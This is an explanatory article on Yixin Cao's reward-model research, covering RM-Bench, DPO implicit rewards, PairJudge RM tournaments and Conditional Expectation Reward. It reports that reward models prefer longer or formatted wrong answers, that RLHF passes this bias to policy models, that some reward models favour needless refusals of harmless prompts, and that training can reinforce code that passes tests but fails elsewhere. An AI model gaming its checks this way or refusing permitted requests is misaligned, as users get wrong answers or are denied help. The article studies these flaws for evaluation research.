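# Yixin Cao's research on the weaknesses of reward models

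## Yixin Cao's career and how reward models work

Yixin Cao is a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai who works on natural language processing, the branch of the field that deals with human language. Cao's earlier papers are mostly about extracting facts from text and organising them in databases. Many of the later ones are about large language models (LLMs), which learn to generate text from large amounts of existing text, and how to tell whether their output is right.

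Part of that later work concerns reward models. A reward model scores an answer to a prompt as a stand-in for human judgement, and developers use the scores to train language models and to choose among their answers. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test of reward models, showed that many of them score a wrong answer above a correct one when the wrong answer is longer or better formatted. The paper lists six authors in this order: Yantao Liu (Fudan University), Zijun Yao (Tsinghua University), Rui Min (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology), Yixin Cao (Fudan), Lei Hou (Tsinghua) and Juanzi Li (Tsinghua). The computer science bibliography dblp lists the version published at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, under *Yixin Cao 0002*, along with a January 2025 follow-up by the same six authors.

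### Career and research aims

Cao earned a bachelor's degree at Nanchang University in 2009, a master's at the Beijing Institute of Technology in 2012 and a doctorate at Tsinghua in 2018. Cao then held two research posts in Singapore, a fellowship at the National University of Singapore and a research assistant professorship at Nanyang Technological University, before joining Singapore Management University as an assistant professor in January 2022. The dates come from Singapore Management University's *Yixin Cao*, a curriculum vitae, and the two research posts from Underline's *Yixin Cao*, a short biography on a site that hosts conference talks.

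Cao moved to Fudan between December 2023, when Cao's papers still gave the Singapore address, and October 2024, when the RM-Bench preprint appeared. The move had probably happened by mid-2024, because dblp has a separate record, *Yixin Cao 0006*, for a Yixin Cao at Fudan's School of Computer Science, and it includes papers from that June and July with Jiahao Ying and Wei Tang, two of Cao's regular co-authors. Both records need some care. The main one still gives Singapore Management University as the affiliation, and the Fudan one also contains 2022 papers on football results and campus internet traffic that look like somebody else's. dblp lists four more researchers of the same name.

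In the Singapore CV, Cao aims to get language models to make trustworthy predictions, which involves correct factual knowledge, "responsible commonsense knowledge" and logical reasoning. *Research Statement* (Cao, 2023) develops this aim into a research programme. One part would use stored knowledge as an external memory for checking a model's output and correcting its factual errors. Another would use symbolic knowledge, meaning explicit facts and rules, to make a model's reasoning stricter and easier to follow. Both parts draw on knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as entities joined by named relations. A program can look up an entry such as (Paris, capital of, France), count it or chain it to other entries, none of which is straightforward with what a language model has learned about Paris.

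The remaining part of the programme is evaluation, which includes RM-Bench. In the statement, Cao complained that paying people to assemble test questions and judge language models' answers is expensive, and that test questions can leak into the training data, making models look better than they are. Cao had put the worry more bluntly in a talk in Beijing in March 2023. In the abstract, published in Renmin University of China's *Trustworthy Natural Language Processing with Knowledge Guidance* (2023), Cao describes using LLMs as a source of knowledge for checking facts and getting some "ridiculous results" that prompted the question "who watches the super-powerful LLMs". Cao proposed combining them with knowledge graphs. The abstract discusses reliability but not alignment, the wider problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Readers can judge Cao's views on alignment only from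 the research papers.

### How a reward model learns to score

Nobody has a formula for a good answer, and people are poor at scoring answers consistently, but they find it fairly easy to say which of two answers is better. Reward models therefore learn from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a better response (called "chosen") and a worse one (called "rejected").

To build the model, developers usually start from a large language model that has already learned from a great deal of text, and add a final layer that outputs a number where the original would output words. Call that number R(x, y), the reward for response y to prompt x. Some reward models output several numbers, for correctness and verbosity, say, but the single score is the basic case. At first the numbers are meaningless. Training changes the model's parameters to make the following quantity, the loss, as small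 as possible on average over all the pairs:

−log σ(R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. One can read σ of the difference as the probability, going by the model's scores, that a judge would pick the chosen response. The loss is then a penalty for having given a low probability to what the judge in fact did. Some made-up scores show how it behaves (with natural logarithms):

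| Score of chosen response | Score of rejected response | Difference | σ(difference) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 4 | −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The loss is almost zero when the model puts a pair in the right order by a wide margin, and large when it puts the pair in the wrong order. The slope of the loss follows the same pattern. Its size is 1 − σ(difference), so the last row of the table affects the parameters about twenty times as strongly as the first.

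The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both would not change the loss, so a reward of 4 has no meaning by itself, and comparing it with a reward for another prompt is risky. The loss also has no term for truth, only a label for which response the judge preferred. Rewarding any feature that tends to appear in preferred responses will therefore lower the loss, whether or not that feature was the judge's reason.

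### Measuring a reward model by pairwise accuracy

Researchers usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs not seen in training that it ranks correctly, with R(x, chosen) greater than R(x, rejected). Liu and colleagues use this measure throughout. The size of the margin doesn't matter, so a pair ranked correctly by 0.01 counts as much as one ranked correctly by 5.

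Each pair has two possible orders, so random guessing gets 50% on average. This makes the scale easy to misread for anyone used to school marks. A reward model that scores 70% is two-fifths of the way from random guessing to a perfect score. Small samples make scores harder to interpret, because random guessing on 100 pairs will score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty. On a large sample, a model with no information would score close to 50%, so one that scores 30% must be responding to something in the answers that leads it to the wrong choice.

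### What developers use the scores for

The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained is called the policy model, because in reinforcement learning a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The policy model writes responses to a large set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, often Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then adjusts the policy model to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so, and the cycle repeats. Human judges supply the preference pairs at the start, but the reward model does the scoring after that, which allows many more responses to be scored than people could read.

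Developers normally add a brake. Written out, the policy model is trying to maximise

average R(x, y) − β × (distance from the reference model)

where the reference model is typically a copy of the policy model from before this stage of training, the distance is a standard measure of how far the two sets of probabilities have drifted apart (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and β is a positive number that sets how much drift costs. Without the brake, the policy model can wander off into strange text that happens to score well.

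Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy model unchanged. The model generates N answers to the same prompt, a selection method ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. With a reward model as the selector, extra computing time produces better answers, provided the selector is good. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of eight attempts is right is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, so a perfect selector would return a right answer that often. A selector that picks at random would return one 30% of the time, the same as a single attempt, which takes an eighth of the computing time. A selector biased towards wrong answers would do worse than a single attempt.

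### The reward inside a DPO model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a way to train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, gave their paper the subtitle *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, and the secret is a piece of algebra. The objective in RLHF, reward minus the cost of drift, has an exact solution. The best possible policy model takes each response's probability under the reference model and multiplies it by e^(R(x, y)/β), then divides by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

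R(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy model gives to response y, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's. The constant Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. What remains is the log-ratio: a response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was before. DPO puts this expression into the same preference loss as above and trains the policy model on it directly.

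So anyone with a DPO model and its reference model can use the pair as a reward model, and Liu and colleagues tested a number of these pairs. (They omit the factor β from the log-ratio, which rescales the scores without changing their order.) The reference model can change which response scores higher. Suppose it gives the chosen response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.10, and training moves these to 0.04 and 0.05. Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same. The trained model still gives the rejected response a higher probability. But the chosen response's probability has doubled, for a log-ratio of 0.69, and the rejected one's has halved, for −0.69, so the implicit reward ranks them correctly. When the reference model is not available, Liu and colleagues set its probability to 1 for every response. The score then depends only on the trained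 model's probability, which in this example ranks the rejected response higher.

### How a flaw reaches the policy model

If a reward model gives one point for a correct answer and half a point for every hundred words beyond the minimum, a wrong answer with 300 extra words scores 1.5, while a correct answer of minimum length scores 1.

When a reward model scores a long wrong answer highest, Best-of-N sampling gives that answer directly to the user. The problem tends to get worse as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a wrong answer long enough to outscore every correct one.

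RLHF builds the reward model's bias toward length into the policy model. The algorithm has access only to the score, not to what the human judges wanted, and it strengthens whatever raised the score. Writing more is also much easier to learn than being right, because it works on every prompt, whereas learning to answer a chemistry question does little for the next question about tax law. Random errors in the score would largely cancel out over thousands of prompts, but a bias toward length pushes in the same direction each time. The penalty for drifting from the starting model slows this process, but it slows useful changes too, because it measures only how far the model has moved. DPO has no separate reward model, but the policy model can still learn the bias directly from the data. If the chosen responses in the training pairs are mostly the longer ones, it can lower its loss by making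 long responses more probable.

A flaw of this kind can be hard to see in an ordinary accuracy figure. Liu and colleagues point out that builders of test sets often save money by taking the better response from a stronger language model and the worse one from a weaker model. The two models usually differ in style as well as quality. If the better response is longer in 80% of the pairs, a reward model that only counted words would score 80%.

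## How RM-Bench tests reward models and what it found

Liu and colleagues begin with an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone opens its box. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a one-sentence answer that correctly described the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", a different phenomenon, made the answer wrong but only lowered the score to 4.47. A third answer repeated the error, added a few words about how paradoxical quantum mechanics is, and scored highest, at 4.66.

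Under pairwise accuracy, the first comparison counts as correct, even with a margin of only 0.01, and the second counts as a mistake. RM-Bench repeats both kinds of comparison over more than a thousand prompts. Some comparisons pair a right answer with a subtly wrong one in the same style, and others give the wrong answer the advantage of greater length or more formatting.

### Where the right and wrong answers come from

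The standard test in 2024 was RewardBench, which *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes as 2,984 cases covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. It typically pairs a strong language model's answer with a weak one's, so a reward model can pick the better answer by its style. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that in mathematics, the better answer often puts its final result in a box, while the worse one puts it after the label "# Answer". Liu and colleagues removed many such clues by having one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, write both answers in about four-fifths of their pairs.

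RM-Bench takes its chat questions from AlpacaEval, a public set of prompts. Removing those that did not depend on facts left 519. GPT-4o answered each question and then, under a different prompt, rewrote its answer to include a factual error. Human annotators kept a pair only if the original answer was correct and the rewrite did contain the error, which left about a third of the questions.

For code and mathematics, the errors came from a good model, GPT-4o, rather than being planted. The researchers had GPT-4o answer each problem several times with some randomness, then used unit tests (for code) or the known solution (for mathematics) to separate right answers from wrong ones. They kept one of each and dropped any problem that GPT-4o always or never solved. One task is to write a Python function that rounds to the nearest whole number, with halves going away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes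 15. The wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding, which rounds halves to the nearest even number and turns 14.5 into 14.

The safety prompts come in two groups. Some sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. For these, the better answer is helpful and the worse one is a refusal, written by GPT-4o under instructions to be overly cautious. The other prompts are harmful, and the better answer is a refusal. Using both groups exposes reward models that favor refusals regardless of the prompt. When both answers had the same style, StableLM 2 12B preferred the better answer for 99% of the harmful prompts and 38% of the harmless ones.

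The harmful prompts have a weakness, though, because GPT-4o wrote the refusals while an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, wrote the unsafe answers. A reward model could distinguish the two models' outputs without weighing the harm, using the kind of clue that RM-Bench was supposed to remove. A refusal is also easy to distinguish from instructions for robbing a bank.

The preprint's table lists 1,327 prompts: 529 for mathematics, 441 for safety, 228 for code and 129 for chat. Its text gives 183 for chat, so the real total is probably 1,381, because the published chat scores match the text. Each prompt has three comparisons, which makes 549 for 183 prompts and 387 for 129. One reward model's chat score of 33.88% is 186 correct out of 549, and no whole number out of 387 gives that percentage.

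### Three styles and nine comparisons

Left to itself, GPT-4o writes long answers in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold type and lists. Liu and colleagues asked it to strip the formatting from each answer, which gave a detailed version in plain text, and then to summarise the result, which gave a concise one. Every prompt therefore has three correct answers and three wrong ones. A reward model scores all six, and each correct answer meets each wrong one:

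| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed, plain | Wrong answer: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct answer: detailed, plain** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct answer: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy, Normal and Hard Accuracy are each the average of the three cells with that label, and the overall score is the average of these three accuracies. Hard Accuracy measures how often a reward model prefers the correct answer when the wrong one is longer or better formatted.

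A reward model that always preferred longer, more formatted answers would score 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. One that always preferred the plainest answer would score 0% on Easy and 100% on Hard. Both would average 50%, the same as guessing. So the average can hide a bias, and a high Hard Accuracy means little unless Easy Accuracy is high too.

Summarising also changes the content of an answer, not just its style. The paper prints a full set of six answers about the cat, in which the long correct one gives the date of the thought experiment and describes the apparatus, while the concise one does neither. A long wrong answer can likewise contain more true information than the short correct answer it is compared with. A reward model that prefers the long answer is still wrong, but it may be rewarding information and not just length. A summary could also leave out the error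 and so turn a "wrong" answer into a right one, and the preprint describes no separate check for that.

Comparing the plain and Markdown versions of the long answers should avoid both problems, because GPT-4o had instructions not to change the content. But in the safety domain, the plain versions average less than half the length of the Markdown ones (172 tokens, or word fragments, against 385 for the correct answers). Removing asterisks and hash signs would not shorten a text that much, so GPT-4o probably cut some content too.

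### The scores in 2024

Liu and colleagues published results for 36 reward models in October 2024. These four show the range, in per cent:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B (Chatbot Arena data) | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 |

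Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best overall score of the 36 models, had a Hard Accuracy of 46.6%. The abstract makes this figure sound like an average over several models when it says that "state-of-the-art models achieve an average performance of only 46.6%" when style interferes. The mean Hard Accuracy of all 36 is about 44%, and 26 of them fell below 50%.

Skywork's 46.6% also depends heavily on safety, where its Hard Accuracy was about 93%. It scored 33.9% in chat, 30.7% in code and 28.4% in mathematics, all below the 50% expected from random guessing. Its Normal Accuracy on code, measured with style held equal, was only 57%, which helps to explain why. The model could barely detect the errors, and when the signal from the content is that weak, even a modest bias toward long answers will determine which answer scores higher.

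SOLAR shows the opposite pattern, with higher Hard Accuracy than Easy Accuracy. It did better when the correct answer was the plainer one, which suggests a bias towards short answers. In mathematics it scored 60% on Hard and 44% on Easy. Ranking reward models by Hard Accuracy alone would have put SOLAR near the top, just behind a DPO model with the same bias.

The researchers also compared DPO models, which supply an implicit reward, with ordinary reward models trained on the same preference data. The DPO models had higher average accuracy on all four datasets, by 2 to 5 points. Without the reference model, they had lower average accuracy on all four, probably because a response's raw probability shrinks with every added word. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO has promise for reward modelling. On the Nectar dataset, however, the DPO model's Hard Accuracy was 20 points lower (25.4% against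 45.4%), so its higher average there did not come from better resistance to style.

Another possible remedy is to score correctness and verbosity separately, as Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward does. If this worked, a wrong answer would get a low correctness score whatever its length. Liu and colleagues plotted the two scores for concise and detailed answers. Right and wrong answers were clearly separated only in safety. In mathematics and code they overlapped heavily, so a separate verbosity score can't help much there.

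### Do higher scores lead to better policy models?

A reward model is only useful if it improves the answers that users see. The RM-Bench preprint's evidence that its results correlate with the performance of policy models is weaker than its abstract suggests. The abstract says they correlate "strongly", and Liu and colleagues kept that word for the ICLR 2025 version.

The evidence comes from four reward models, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset, and four policy models trained against them with PPO. Everything else was the same, including the starting model, Tulu 2 13B. Liu and colleagues first compared each reward model's Hard Accuracy in chat with how well its policy model performed on a chat test after the graders corrected for length and Markdown. The correlation was positive, but three of the reward models have Hard Accuracies between 12.6% and 20.2%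 and the fourth has 52.8%, so the trend depends largely on that one model.

They then compared RM-Bench scores with the policy models' results in mathematics, code and safety, and found a correlation of r = 0.55 (p = 0.07). For RewardBench, the correlation was r = 0.21 (p = 0.51). These p-values fit twelve data points, one for each reward model in each area. With so few points, the 95% interval around 0.55 runs from about zero to 0.85, which includes RewardBench's 0.21. The interval should be even wider, because this calculation treats three results from the same reward model as independent. The researchers also used Hard Accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal Accuracy for code, arguing that code answers tend to look alike. That's reasonable, but such choices make a chance correlation more likely.

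In best-of-N sampling, reward models with higher RM-Bench scores also picked better answers to code and mathematics problems. Together, the experiments make it plausible that RM-Bench is a better guide than RewardBench, but they don't establish it. Liu and colleagues warn that the relation may not hold for other starting models or training methods.

Later work gives more reason for caution. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models with similar scores on three other tests produced very different policy models. The reward rose steadily in both training runs, but the policy model trained with one of them, RRM-32B, got much worse at general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks. RM-Bench was not one of the three tests, but it is unlikely to have revealed the problem, since Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, list RRM-32B at 85.4% on it, far above any result from 2024.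 Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RMB*, built another test because they were also concerned that existing ones may not reflect how reward models perform in use. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, still describes the link between accuracy and policy performance as "poorly understood".

### How far scores have risen since

Later models have surpassed the 2024 figures. The first large improvement came from language models that reason at length before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues later added a result for DeepSeek-R1, which read both answers side by side and chose one. It averaged 85.3%, with a Hard Accuracy of 80.2%. In mathematics its Hard Accuracy was 93.0%, almost the same as its overall mathematics score of 93.6%; a model that can solve the problem itself has little need to judge by style.

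More surprisingly, ordinary reward models caught up. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), a separate team at Skywork AI, kept the standard preference loss and concentrated on the data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources. Human annotators with access to search engines and other tools checked a small part, and language models used those human labels as examples when judging the rest. The team trained its main models on the 26 million pairs that passed, and an experimental version on those pairs plus discarded ones with the labels swapped.

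| Reward model or judge | Year | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 2025 | – | – | 80.2 | 85.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 2025 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, experimental | 2025 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |
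| Qwen3.5-27B as judge | 2026 | – | – | – | 89.8 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | 2026 | – | – | – | 91.5 |

In June 2026, the standard Llama version still ranked ahead of everything else in Chen and colleagues' comparison, including their own Skill-RM, which gives a judge model a written procedure, checklists and tools.

Better data can remove most of the style bias, at least as RM-Bench measures it, so the bias is not built into the preference loss. But when Liu, Zeng and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs in an earlier experiment, the reward model did not improve.

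Small differences in the table may not be meaningful, for two reasons. First, scores for the same reward model can differ between papers. InternLM2-20B has a Hard Accuracy of 50.7% in the RM-Bench preprint and 62.8% in the Skywork paper. Second, some training and test material could overlap, because RM-Bench took its prompts from well-known public collections and Skywork's pairs come from more than 40 public sources.

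Some newer reward models still have the problem. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on one of Skywork's older datasets and got a Hard Accuracy of 42.4%. They then estimated how each training pair affected the model's losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons, reweighted the pairs accordingly, and trained again. Hard Accuracy rose to 56.6%, but Easy Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and the average barely changed.

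The new reward model also did much worse on harmless prompts that sound alarming. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to training pairs in which a long, helpful answer beats a short refusal. The method gave these pairs less weight because they teach a reward model to favor length, but they also teach it not to reward needless refusals. A more detailed target that treated each subject area separately avoided the drop, but it produced a smaller gain on Hard (10 points instead of 14) and a larger loss on another test, RewardBench 2. The RewardBench 2 result is important because RM-Bench was both the training target and the main measure of success.

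### What other tests add

RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues mention a reward model that strongly preferred code without any explanation, a preference their measures do not capture, and they suspect that stock phrases such as "think step by step" may also raise scores undeservedly. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fein and others that found biases towards length and flattery, as well as other biases, in five reward models, including some from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. A reward model can evidently score high on RM-Bench and still show style bias elsewhere.

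RewardBench 2, the 2025 successor to RewardBench, covers factual accuracy, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and ties between equally good answers. Reward models have to pick the best answer from a group, which is closer to Best-of-N sampling than choosing between two. The standard Skywork-Reward-V2 model scores 92.8% on RM-Bench but 84.1% on RewardBench 2, and only 66.2% on the precise instruction following part. It does worse still on IF-RewardBench, where models rank all the answers by how well they follow instructions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct ranking and 0 is none, Chen and colleagues report 0.13 for the Skywork model and 0.41 for plain Qwen3.5-27B, which scores lower than the Skywork model on RM-Bench.

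Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) suspect that part of the recent progress in reward models comes from overfitting to familiar tests. In *reWordBench*, they systematically altered the inputs to reward models to see whether the scores held up. They also trained reward models to be more robust to such changes and used them to align language models. The aligned models' answers won up to 59% of comparisons with answers from models aligned using a standard reward model, where 50% would mean no difference.

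## Two alternatives to scoring answers with a reward model

Three months after the RM-Bench preprint, the same six researchers published a way to choose among answers without scoring them. In *PairJudge RM* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025), they trained a language model to read two solutions to a mathematics problem side by side and mark each one right or wrong. Cao has since co-written a paper on Conditional Expectation Reward (March 2026), a training method that needs no separate reward model. It uses the policy model's own probabilities and the known correct answer to a question.

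### Judging solutions in pairs

Scores can be erratic even when style plays no part. Liu and colleagues give the example of a problem about a regular hexagon made of six equilateral triangles, each with a perimeter of 21 inches. The correct answer, the hexagon's perimeter, is 42 inches. They had a judge examine one solution at a time and used its probability of writing "correct" as the score. Two nearly identical correct solutions got 0.0006 and 0.9999. PairJudge RM marked both as correct.

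Scores can also be too coarse to distinguish between answers. In an experiment from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), scoring answers separately left 59.8% of pairs tied, while comparing them directly left 3.9% tied.

PairJudge RM is instructed to start by comparing the two solutions' final answers. If they differ, at most one can be right. The model then checks each solution step by step, giving its evidence before its verdict. It labels each solution correct or incorrect, and can label both incorrect.

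Its training data came from NuminaMath, a public collection of about 860,000 problems ranging from school exercises to olympiads. Liu and colleagues removed proofs, multiple-choice questions and badly formatted items, which left about 426,000. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, wrote 24 solutions to each problem, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash compared solutions in pairs. Of Gemini's 2.2 million judgements, 1.3 million were right about both solutions. The researchers kept the 432,000 of these that strictly followed the required format, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, to reproduce Gemini's reasoning and verdicts. The filter removes wrong verdicts, but not bad reasoning that reaches a correct verdict.

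### The knockout tournament

To pick one solution out of many, PairJudge RM needs a schedule of comparisons. Liu and colleagues use a knockout tournament:

1. Put solutions with the same final answer in the same team.
2. Pair each solution with one from a different team, and have PairJudge RM judge every pair.
3. If it marks one solution right and the other wrong, the right one advances. If it marks both right, pick one at random to advance. If it marks both wrong, both go out.
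4. Repeat with the survivors until only one is left or all of them have the same answer.

Suppose four solutions to the hexagon problem give 42, 84, 126 and 21, and the draw pairs 42 with 126 and 84 with 21. If PairJudge RM makes no mistakes, 42 advances, 84 and 21 are both eliminated, and the tournament ends after two judgements. If it wrongly marks 84 as correct, 84 meets 42 in a final, which takes a third judgement. If it wrongly rejects 42 in the first round, the correct answer is lost, because no other solution has it. With dozens of solutions, a common answer appears many times and can survive a few wrong judgements. The published algorithm doesn't specify what to return if every remaining solution is eliminated.

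Each judgement removes at least one solution, so N solutions need at most N − 1 judgements. For 64 solutions, that is at most 63, while comparing every pair would take 2,016. The judgements within a round can run in parallel, but each round must wait for the previous one. Every judgement also requires a written check of two solutions, whereas an ordinary reward model only outputs a number. Liu and colleagues name the extra time as their method's main limitation.

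*Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) had already used a tournament to choose among responses, also with about N − 1 comparisons. Liu and colleagues added the teams and the written reasoning.

### How much it gains over majority voting

Majority voting is a simpler method that generates many solutions and returns the most common final answer. It needs no judge, and it works well when wrong solutions lead to many different answers. It fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

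Liu and colleagues compared the methods on MATH-500, a set of 500 mostly school-level problems, and on the harder Olympiad Bench. Three language models wrote the solutions, and each method chose among 16, 32 or 64 of them. These are the average accuracies over those nine settings, in per cent:

| Selection method | MATH-500 | Olympiad Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (a single attempt) | 58.3 | 24.6 |
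| Best scoring reward model | 66.3 | 30.0 |
| Majority voting | 69.4 | 32.8 |
| PairJudge RM with tournament | 73.0 | 33.9 |

Majority voting beat every scoring reward model on average, so PairJudge RM is best compared with it. On Olympiad Bench, PairJudge RM was only about a point ahead of majority voting, and voting won two of the nine settings. On MATH-500, PairJudge RM led by 5.5 points on solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but by under 3 points on solutions by the other two models. Llama 3.1 8B also wrote the solutions used to train PairJudge RM, so the training data included many of that model's typical mistakes.

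The abstract reports a relative improvement of 40% to 60% over scoring reward models, not over voting, on the harder half of MATH-500. On the hardest quarter, accuracy with solutions by Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14% to 22%.

To isolate the effect of judging in pairs, Liu and colleagues trained another model to judge single solutions, using the same problems and computing budget. PairJudge RM was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for the single-solution judge. Part of this advantage may come from the test's design, because the two solutions in each pair always had different answers, so at least one had to be wrong. Most of the advantage disappeared when the task was to choose among 64 solutions, where PairJudge RM reached 79.2% and the single-solution judge combined with majority voting reached 78.6%.

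All of these tests used math problems, with solutions written by models from 2024. Liu and colleagues did not test PairJudge RM for style bias. The candidate solutions for each problem all came from the same language model, so they probably differed little in style.

### Later uses and tests of the tournament

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) adopted the knockout tournament for a judge, RRM-32B, that handles general questions as well as mathematics. RRM-32B is also the reward model used in the failed training run in *R-Align*. It reasons about two answers and must pick one, with no ties. When choosing among 32 answers to each mathematics problem, it was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 56.3% for an older Skywork scoring model with 27 billion parameters.

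The same researchers tried a round-robin, which compares every answer with every other and converts the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. With eight answers to choose from, this raised accuracy only from 90.0% to 90.3%, although a round-robin takes 28 comparisons and a knockout takes seven. Liu and colleagues had suggested turning tournament results into rewards for training, and the Reward Reasoning Model team did this with Elo ratings. Trained this way, without reference answers, their policy model improved steadily on two tests of general and scientific knowledge.

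The tournament has done less well with general-purpose language models as judges. Yao, Gastpar and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Consistency*, tested it on competition mathematics with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. It beat majority voting in 8 of 12 settings but lost to weighted voting in 11. In weighted voting, the judge scores each solution separately, and the score sets the weight of that solution's vote. PairJudge RM was meant to replace this kind of separate scoring. When the solutions came from weak models, the tournament averaged 45.8% and majority voting 50.3%. With the three weakest models, the tournament got 9.3%, worse than picking a solution at random (11.2%), because few solutions were right and a right one had to win every round to be chosen.

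*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) used stronger generators, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with smaller models as judges. When the judges were asked only which solution was better, the tournament lost to majority voting in 6 of 10 settings, even with five judgements per match. Results improved when each of the five judgements covered a different aspect, such as logical soundness. This version beat majority voting in 9 of the 10 settings, and accuracy with GPT-5.2 on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 69.3% to 82.7%. The question judges are asked therefore seems to matter at least as much as the tournament.

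Guan and Du also tested the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, one of the top scorers on RM-Bench. It beat majority voting in eight of 15 settings, tied in one and lost in six. A reward model may therefore not improve on majority voting even if it has little measured style bias.

### Rewards that a program can check

A tournament still relies on a model to judge which answers are right. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program instead compares the final answer with a reference answer, or runs the policy model's code against tests. It usually gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and training then proceeds as in RLHF. A program that checks only the final answer gives no reward for a long explanation or neat headings.

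RLVR has produced large gains in mathematics and coding, but *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) stresses that these gains depend on the checker. Code can pass the available tests and still fail on other inputs, and training then makes the model write such code more often.

Another limitation is that the correct answer to many questions can be worded in different ways. If the question is whether quantum physics is deterministic and the reference answer is "No", a typical checker rejects "Quantum physics is not deterministic". Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) try to extend RLVR to such questions in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*. All three work at Fudan, and Cao is the corresponding author.

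### How Conditional Expectation Reward works

Conditional Expectation Reward (CER) assumes that two answers with the same meaning tend to follow from the same reasoning. It rewards a generated answer based on how likely the model is to give the reference answer in the contexts that produce the generated one.

To estimate this, the policy model writes M solutions to the question, s₁ to s_M, where a solution is the working without the final answer. For each one, the researchers calculate two probabilities: π(a|s), that the model would follow the solution with the answer a, and π(a\*|s), that it would follow it with the reference answer a\*. The reward is

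R(a, a\*) = Σ π(a|sⱼ) π(a\*|sⱼ) / Σ π(a|sⱼ)

with both sums running over the M solutions. This is a weighted average of the reference answer's probabilities, in which the solutions most likely to lead to a count the most.

Take two solutions to the quantum question. After the first, the model gives "No" with probability 0.7 and the longer wording with probability 0.08. After the second, which is more confused, the figures are 0.2 and 0.01. The longer wording earns

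(0.08 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.2) / (0.08 + 0.01) = 0.058 / 0.09 ≈ 0.64

The wording itself is improbable, but that does not lower its reward, because only the ratio of 0.08 to 0.01 affects the result. With some invented figures for the other possible answers, the full picture is:

| Answer | Probability after solution 1 | Probability after solution 2 | CER | Exact matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (the reference answer) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 1 |
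| "Quantum physics is not deterministic" | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0 |
| "Yes" | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0 |
| All other answers together | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0 |

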